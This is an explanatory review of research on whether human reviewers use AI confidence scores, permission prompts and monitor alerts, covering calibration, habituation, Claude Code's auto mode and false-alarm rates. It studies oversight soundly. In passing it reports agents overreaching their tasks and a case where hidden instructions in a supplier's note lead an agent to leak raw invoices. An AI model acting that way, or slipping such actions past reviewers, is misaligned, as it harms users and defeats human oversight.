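# Do human reviewers use the confidence signals AI systems show them?

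## What the signals are and what it means to use one

Many AI systems show the people who check their work some sign of how likely that work is to be wrong. A diagnostic program prints a percentage beside its finding. A chatbot's answer includes a warning that a date may be wrong. Designers hope that people will look harder where the system is likely to be wrong and save time elsewhere. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have run experiments to test whether people do this. The experiments focus on reviewers, meaning people who can accept, change or block what an AI system proposes or does.

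A radiologist is reading mammograms in a screening programme. The software marks a region on one image as suspicious and prints "90%" next to it. The radiologist can call the woman back for more tests or clear her. Cancer is rare among the women screened (its base rate is low), so most images need no action. On average the software helps. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 Swedish women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. But Sánchez also reports smaller and weaker studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI missed a cancer. The printed percentage matters most in those cases, and it can warn the radiologist only if it tends to be lower when the software is wrong.

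### Three kinds of signal

The percentage on the mammogram is a confidence score, a number or label for the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Here it comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories by assigning each category a probability. If the classifier assigns 0.90 to cancer and 0.10 to no cancer, its answer is "cancer" with 90% confidence. If the probabilities are reversed, its answer is "no cancer", also with 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that neural network classifiers produce these probabilities directly. Other methods estimate confidence from the spread of outputs across several versions of a model.

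Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also compute probabilities, but over fragments of text, and the companies that sell access to them often keep those numbers hidden. Developers therefore tend to ask the model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. When a reviewer reads "95% sure" in a chatbot's reply, that number is more generated text, and it need not reflect what goes on inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal representation that tracks accuracy well, and a separate one behind the stated confidence. The two are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

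An uncertainty flag is a mark or phrase indicating to the reviewer that an answer, or part of it, may be wrong. The model may write the phrase itself, or the interface may add a mark whenever a confidence score is below a cut-off. Such a mark carries less information than the score, since answers just below the cut-off and far below it get the same mark. But a flag can point to one doubtful sentence in a long reply, which a single score for the whole reply cannot do.

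A monitor alert comes from a second model that reads the first one's outputs or actions, rates how suspicious each is, and warns the reviewer when the rating crosses a threshold. If a coding agent asked to tidy a folder issues a command that would erase a database, a monitor can catch it even when the agent reports no doubt about the command. Monitors also make mistakes, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, matters to the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists alerts about anomalous behaviour alongside uncertainty estimates, explanations and system logs as cues an overseer might use.

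### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. With good calibration, nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a program gets eight of ten answers right and puts 80% confidence on each of the ten. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the two errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to show that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse case, a program that puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every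 wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, and a reviewer who knew the pattern could find every error, but a reviewer who took 99% at face value would have little reason to look.

Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The error is 0 for the program that always says 80% and about 0.20 for the 100-or-99 program. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The program that always says 80% scores 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and the 100-or-99 program scores 1, which is perfect.

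In real systems, too, calibration can improve without confidence becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses carried confidence below 50%, with right and wrong answers both clustered at high values. They then trained one of the models with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUC did not rise. The model had only shifted among a few confidence values it used often, until the average was right. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

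*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals whose calibration errors lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. A signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour nevertheless had more than twice the resolution (another measure of discrimination) of the model's verbal confidence. The pooled calibration figures cover different questions for each signal, so the comparison is not quite like-for-like. Discrimination can also depend on when the model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.50 when the model gave it before solving them and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards.

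Some headline scores combine calibration and discrimination in one number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest Google models in the test.

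Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If answers marked 99% are right 80% of the time, a developer can relabel them 80%. This relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination. Li and Steyvers note that improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. Having one property also doesn't guarantee the other. In the benchmark *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), the method with the best discrimination was not the best calibrated.

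### Reliance is not trust

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Over-reliance is hard to count because people might have made the same mistake without the AI. If a radiologist and the software would each have missed the same tumour, a simple count records this as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Most researchers therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It lets researchers measure more cleanly how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice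 is wrong.

Judging reviewers by outcomes can be unfair. Accepting an answer that has a 95% chance of being right is sensible, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. People can fall short of the ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

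Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, which fits the original researchers' suspicion of over-reliance. But this lowered their scores very little, and nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI. Telling them to be more sceptical in general would have recovered almost none of it, whereas a signal with good discrimination, properly used, addresses it directly. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone.

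Many studies skip this work and hand out a questionnaire on trust. Trust is an attitude, and it often doesn't match reliance, which is behaviour, so a trust rating is weak evidence of whether anyone used a signal. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 across all participants, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The correlation was negative within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, and clearly negative in two of them.

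With older kinds of automation, people have changed their behaviour without reporting a change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a human-factors experiment, the aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. Trust ratings did not change, but people's dependence on the aid shifted in the right direction, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the adjustment.

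A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis observe, or may trust it because it tends to agree with them. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that the AI hallucinated and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily for social reasons that had little to do with its competence. Interviews cannot show how common this is. To learn whether a signal changes decisions, a researcher has to record decisions on cases where the right answer is known. For harmful cases, the researcher measures the catch rate, which is the share of actually harmful cases that the reviewer stops.

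### Where a signal can fail

A signal can fail to improve a decision at several points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether a cue is available, whether the overseer notices it, and how the overseer interprets and weighs it. The radiologist may not notice that the number is 60% this time, because the previous hundred numbers in that spot were higher. She may notice it but misread it, for instance by taking 90% at face value when the software is right only 70% of the time at that score. Or she may read it correctly but give it the wrong weight against her own first impression. A bolder display might help a radiologist who misses the number, but it won't help one who sees it and overrules it.

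No display can fix the remaining failure, in which the reviewer notices the warning, understands it, gives it due weight and looks at the image again, but is no better at judging it than the software was.

In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. It marks 70 as high confidence, and 66 of these are right. It marks the other 30 as low confidence, and 14 of these are right. The signal is good, with an AUC of 0.81. The table shows how the number of right final answers depends on the way people review them.

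| What the reviewer does | Right among the 70 high | Right among the 30 low | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Decides the low cases alone, at 60% accuracy | 66 | 18 | 84 |
| Decides the low cases alone, at 45% accuracy | 66 | 13.5 | 79.5 |
| Decides all cases alone, at 60% accuracy | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Decides 30 cases picked at random alone, at 60% accuracy | 58.8 | 15.2 | 74 |

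By following the signal, the reviewer with 60% accuracy gets four more answers right than if she had ignored it, while the reviewer with 45% accuracy gets half an answer fewer. The break-even point is 46.7%, the AI's own accuracy on the low-confidence cases (14 out of 30). Li and Steyvers derive the general rule that reviewers should keep their own answer when the AI's chance of being right, at the confidence shown, is lower than their own, and otherwise take the AI's. The reviewer in the last row sets aside as many AI answers as the one who reaches 84, but gets ten fewer right because she picks the wrong cases.

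Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Unaided, participants were right about 55% of the time. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination, measured by AUC. As AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.99, participants' final accuracy rose from 67% to 78%. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, and the people it advised also reached 78%. The experiment made the signal easier to use because participants saw the correct answer after every trial and could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was, which working reviewers often cannot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much such feedback matters. They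 had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had a record of arguing only for right answers or only for wrong ones. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the chatbot that argued for right answers 67% of the time and on the one that argued for wrong answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, participants relied on them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

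Li and Steyvers's model also has a limit that matches the invented example. When the human's accuracy is close to zero, the best policy is to defer every time, and the AI's discrimination doesn't affect the result. The relevant accuracy is the reviewer's on the flagged cases, which may be well below her average if the images that are hard for the software are also hard for people. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time overall could still be right only 45% of the time on the 30 cases where the warning appears.

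## Approval prompts and warnings that people pass over

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many agents pause before running a command that could do damage and show a permission prompt, with the text of the command and buttons to approve or refuse it. Apart from the command text, the prompt looks the same whether the command is safe or dangerous, so the user, who is the reviewer here, has to identify the dangerous commands by reading them.

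### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Claude Code is the coding agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

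Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through, a catch rate about 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone.

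Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed about the same.

Anthropic's usage data also show that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%, so the share of refusals has since fallen from 7% to 3%. Neither source gives the period or sample behind its figure, and the drop could come from different users or safer commands as well as from less care. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work.

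Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

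Some of these users may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of reviewing each action. In earlier Anthropic data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small.

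### How much the experiment supports

The 97% figure is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. A long run of approvals also doesn't show that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The experiment is much stronger evidence of inattention because its right answer was known.

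Anthropic published the post to justify making auto mode the default in its own product, and it also designed the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wanted more independent confirmation, chiefly of the post's separate claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

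Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version, tested on other data, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Indiscriminate blocking is therefore unlikely to explain the 89%, but no single test measured both the share of dangerous commands caught and the share of harmless ones blocked. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still recommended reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

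The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in a laboratory study of browser warnings, where 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers protecting their own code may well catch more than 13.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and the flagging may pick out different kinds of session in each mode, so we can't be very confident that the classifier caused the difference.

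The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for caution, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the position depended on how far a tester had got, people who clicked quickly would be over-represented among those who had already answered 50 prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which helps to rule out another explanation, that the later commands were harder to recognise.

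Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

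Yan's participants had an easier job because they read plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money, more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, and sessions ended after 18 prompts. Some of the overreaching requests were also fairly harmless, and people may have decided on them by personal preference. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Even so, people who must approve every action evidently don't always approve by reflex.

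### How habituation works

Habituation, the weakening of attention to a stimulus as it repeats, is the usual explanation for results like Anthropic's. When people first see a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it. The next time, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares the warning with the model. If they match, the response weakens and the person relies on the model instead of looking closely. After a break the model fades, and some of the response returns. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it draws attention again.

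*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed this process in 15 people over five days. Each day, participants lay in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. They saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

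Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. The participants' eyes also rested on fewer points, 9.1 per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers included software pictures that the participants had never seen, to separate habituation from tiredness. An earlier paper on the experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), describes a dramatic drop at only the second viewing. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings lost attention more slowly and kept that advantage all week. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) had already found this advantage with brain scans and recordings of mouse movements, but they had not followed people over several days.

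People can pay less attention to a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment that measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on those four. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

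At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, and those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some students may have learned to expect no harm. But this was true of both groups, and the rejection rate fell much less in the group with changing warnings, so habituation probably explains at least part of the decline.

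These figures also show that habituation does not fully explain Anthropic's result. The students started at 87% and got worse over weeks. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can explain the later decline but not the poor start. The students had a short list of what to reject, and more than a third of the warnings they saw contained something on it, whereas the testers had to recognise an unannounced danger in the text of a command.

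The testers may also have brought habits with them. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, examine whether habituation to frequent notifications carries over to rare security warnings. A coding agent offers ideal conditions for such carryover because the dangerous command appears in the same box as hundreds of harmless ones. Vance and colleagues review an older online experiment that closely resembles Anthropic's. Participants dismissed the same dialogue box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when the message inside it changed.

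Changing the look of permission prompts might slow the decline, but none of these experiments tried it on a coding agent. The students' catch rate still fell by 11 points in three weeks when the designs changed. A new look also wouldn't help a user who doesn't understand the command.

Reviews of finished code show signs of a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

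Yu and colleagues think habituation best fits the rise in approvals and the drop in comments. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve a change, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems.

### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings are also familiar, yet many people obey them. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in mid-2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Malware warnings are for sites that can infect the computer, phishing warnings are for sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, and certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypassed to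 reach the site.

| Type of warning | Warnings per affected Chrome installation in about a month | Click-through, Chrome | Click-through, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1.9 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Malware | 2.8 | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Certificate error | 3.7 | 70.2% | 33.0% |

If people become habituated to warnings, they should ignore the most common ones most often, and Chrome users did. The pattern also held among certificate warnings, where the most common error accounted for 56% of warnings and had a click-through rate of 81.8%. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% and had a click-through rate of 57.4%. About half of the click-throughs for the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

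Rarity can't explain everything, though. Affected Chrome users saw only about a third more certificate warnings than malware warnings, but bypassed them three times as often. One likely reason is that malware warnings were almost always right, whereas many certificate warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites, and people learn to discount false alarms. Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how warnings were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who avoided one suspect site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Standing permission rules similarly distort the approval rates of coding agents, because they remove routine approvals from the count.

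People seem only slightly more likely to heed a warning when the stakes are higher. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which participants saw certificate warnings on their bank's website and on a library's. With three different browsers, they clicked through 90%, 55% and 90% of the time at the bank, and 95%, 60% and 100% of the time at the library. The choice of browser made a bigger difference than the choice of site.

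The content and placement of a warning have a clearer effect. Chrome named the specific certificate error in the main warning, and click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox named the error only in a second dialogue box, where people confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link in only 1.6% of cases. Chrome's designers later tried what they called opinionated design, which uses visual cues such as a red lock to steer people towards the safe choice. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, more users then followed the browser's advice.

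Requiring an extra click to get past a warning had no obvious effect. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox required one, but Chrome users got past more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and don't reconsider when asked to click again. They did not run an experiment that varied the number of clicks, so other differences between the browsers could be hiding an effect.

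People probably also heed warnings more often when they have an easy alternative, although none of these studies isolates that effect. A browser warning has a button that leads away from the site, and the user can usually visit another site instead. Refusing an agent's command may delay work that the user wants finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so refusing can also lead to another prompt.

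### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual commands. These are often the same people in the same sessions, so a general unwillingness to review can't explain the difference. People reject plans because they prefer a different design or because the agent misunderstood the request, and most of those plans were probably harmless. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users stopped it.

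Plans differ from command prompts in most of the ways that seemed to matter for browsers. Users see fewer of them, can ask for a new one before any work is lost, and can understand them more easily. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans among the most informative things agents show for approval, and the usual command prompt, a raw command on a single line, among the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that did not show users what a command would do, and 80 involved users who had chosen to approve everything automatically.

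Two experiments help separate these explanations. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 prompts because a model approved the other 8 actions for them. Those 10 included all 7 cases of overreach, with the same descriptions as before. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach cases, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful, at least in sessions too short for much fatigue to build.

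The other experiment kept the number of prompts fixed and varied their content. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third group saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around a statement of what the action would cause, and approved 24.2%. Approval of safe requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%.

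Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, as the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People also took longer on the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds for the last version compared with 16 for the first. At that pace, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, and no participant saw more than 12. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people far more reason to keep looking than they would have at work.

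So the content of plans probably explains much of the attention they get, but reviewing a plan does not replace checking individual actions. In a scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. A careful reviewer would have approved the plan, because the problem arose after the work began. When the agent asks to send the file, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

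## False alarms and why reviewers discount alerts

A monitor that reads everything an agent has done might flag that file of invoices before it goes out. The alert would be true, but it would reach the reviewer in a queue of other alerts, most of which may be false. People who have seen many false alarms often respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Unlike habituation, this effect comes from learning that the alarms are usually wrong. If they are, a reviewer may have good reason to ignore the next one.

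### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9 true alerts. But 1% of 9,990 harmless actions is about 100, so it also raises about 100 false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) of its alerts is:

PPV = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 9 ÷ (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

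The same formula works with rates. If b is the base rate of harmful actions, c is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags, then:

PPV = cb ÷ (cb + f(1 − b))

A well-made monitor can have a low PPV when harmful actions are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its PPV would be 48%.

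Nine of the 109 alerts flag harmful actions, so a reviewer who dismisses every alert is right about 92% of the time but misses all nine. Investigating every alert would find them, but would take about nine hours at five minutes each. Since it takes about 12 investigations to find one harmful action, investigating is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort of about 12 investigations. That is easily true for the deletion of a customer database but probably not for a misplaced draft, so a reviewer who ignores alerts about misplaced drafts is behaving sensibly.

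Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that warnings often have a low PPV even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. To reach a PPV of 50% and still catch nine harmful actions, the monitor in the example would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless actions, less than a tenth of its current rate. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces. Designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

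The monitor's silence is much more informative than its alerts. Only one of the 9,891 actions it doesn't flag is harmful. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out the general pattern that as critical events become rarer, an alarm becomes weaker evidence of trouble and silence becomes stronger evidence of safety.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

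In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved true, which is known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

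Probability matching does worse than the better of the two extreme strategies, responding to every alarm or to none. If 75% of alarms are true and a person can't tell which, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time. In the example with 10,000 actions, a reviewer who matched the PPV would investigate about 9 of the 109 alerts. If she chose them at random, she could expect to find fewer than one of the nine harmful actions. She would do much better if she could tell which nine alerts to investigate.

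Response speed seems to fall more abruptly. Manzey and colleagues report that people in Getty and colleagues' experiment mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true and shifted to slow responses when only 25% were. Many real alarms are true less often than that.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range, with 256 people in four experiments. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while working on at least one other task. The researchers varied how often faults occurred, so that the share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer were true, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

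In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, although checking took time away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small in a third experiment, where checking took more effort, but adding another task in the fourth experiment changed how people responded. Manzey and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bustamante in which only 18% of alarms were true. People in that experiment were better at telling true alarms from false ones when they had information to check them against.

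These results suggest that a monitor alert should come with the evidence behind it, and that reviewers need time to read that evidence. Consistent with this, Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the agent's earlier steps. But participants in laboratory studies lose very little by ignoring an alarm. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the most a student could lose through poor performance was an €8 bonus.

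PPV also doesn't fully explain how people respond to alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching for road hazards ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

### False alarms compared with misses

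An alarm system can also miss a real problem. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action when the alarm is silent "reliance", a narrower meaning of reliance than the one used for AI advice. People's responses don't fully follow the rational pattern, in which false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while reporting when a hard-to-read gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught all 40 out-of-range readings but also raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range readings.

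The researchers used d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well people told failures from normal readings, with higher scores being better. Students with no alarm scored 3.03. Those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from having no alarm, and those who had the false alarms scored 2.04, which was clearly worse.

Students in the false-alarm group responded to 93% of the real alarms, so the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to ignore alarms, doesn't explain their low score. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They had at least 18 seconds to read the gauge after each alarm, so many of these errors may have come from trusting the alarm without checking the gauge. The students whose alarm missed most failures found 95% of the missed ones themselves.

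Students in the false-alarm group also did worse on the joystick task, tracking the target less well than those with the perfect alarm even before any alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were diverting attention to the gauge while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure. With about eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

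An alarm can therefore be worse than no alarm. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. Bartlett and McCarley later reported results consistent with that estimate in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. An aid that was 85% or 96% reliable improved people's signal detection, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

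The 70% figure doesn't transfer well to monitors that look for rare events. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, and half of the cases in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were failures. The monitor in the 10,000-action example is right about 99% of the time, yet only 8% of its alerts are true. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. For rare events, a developer has to report the PPV and the catch rate separately.

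### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

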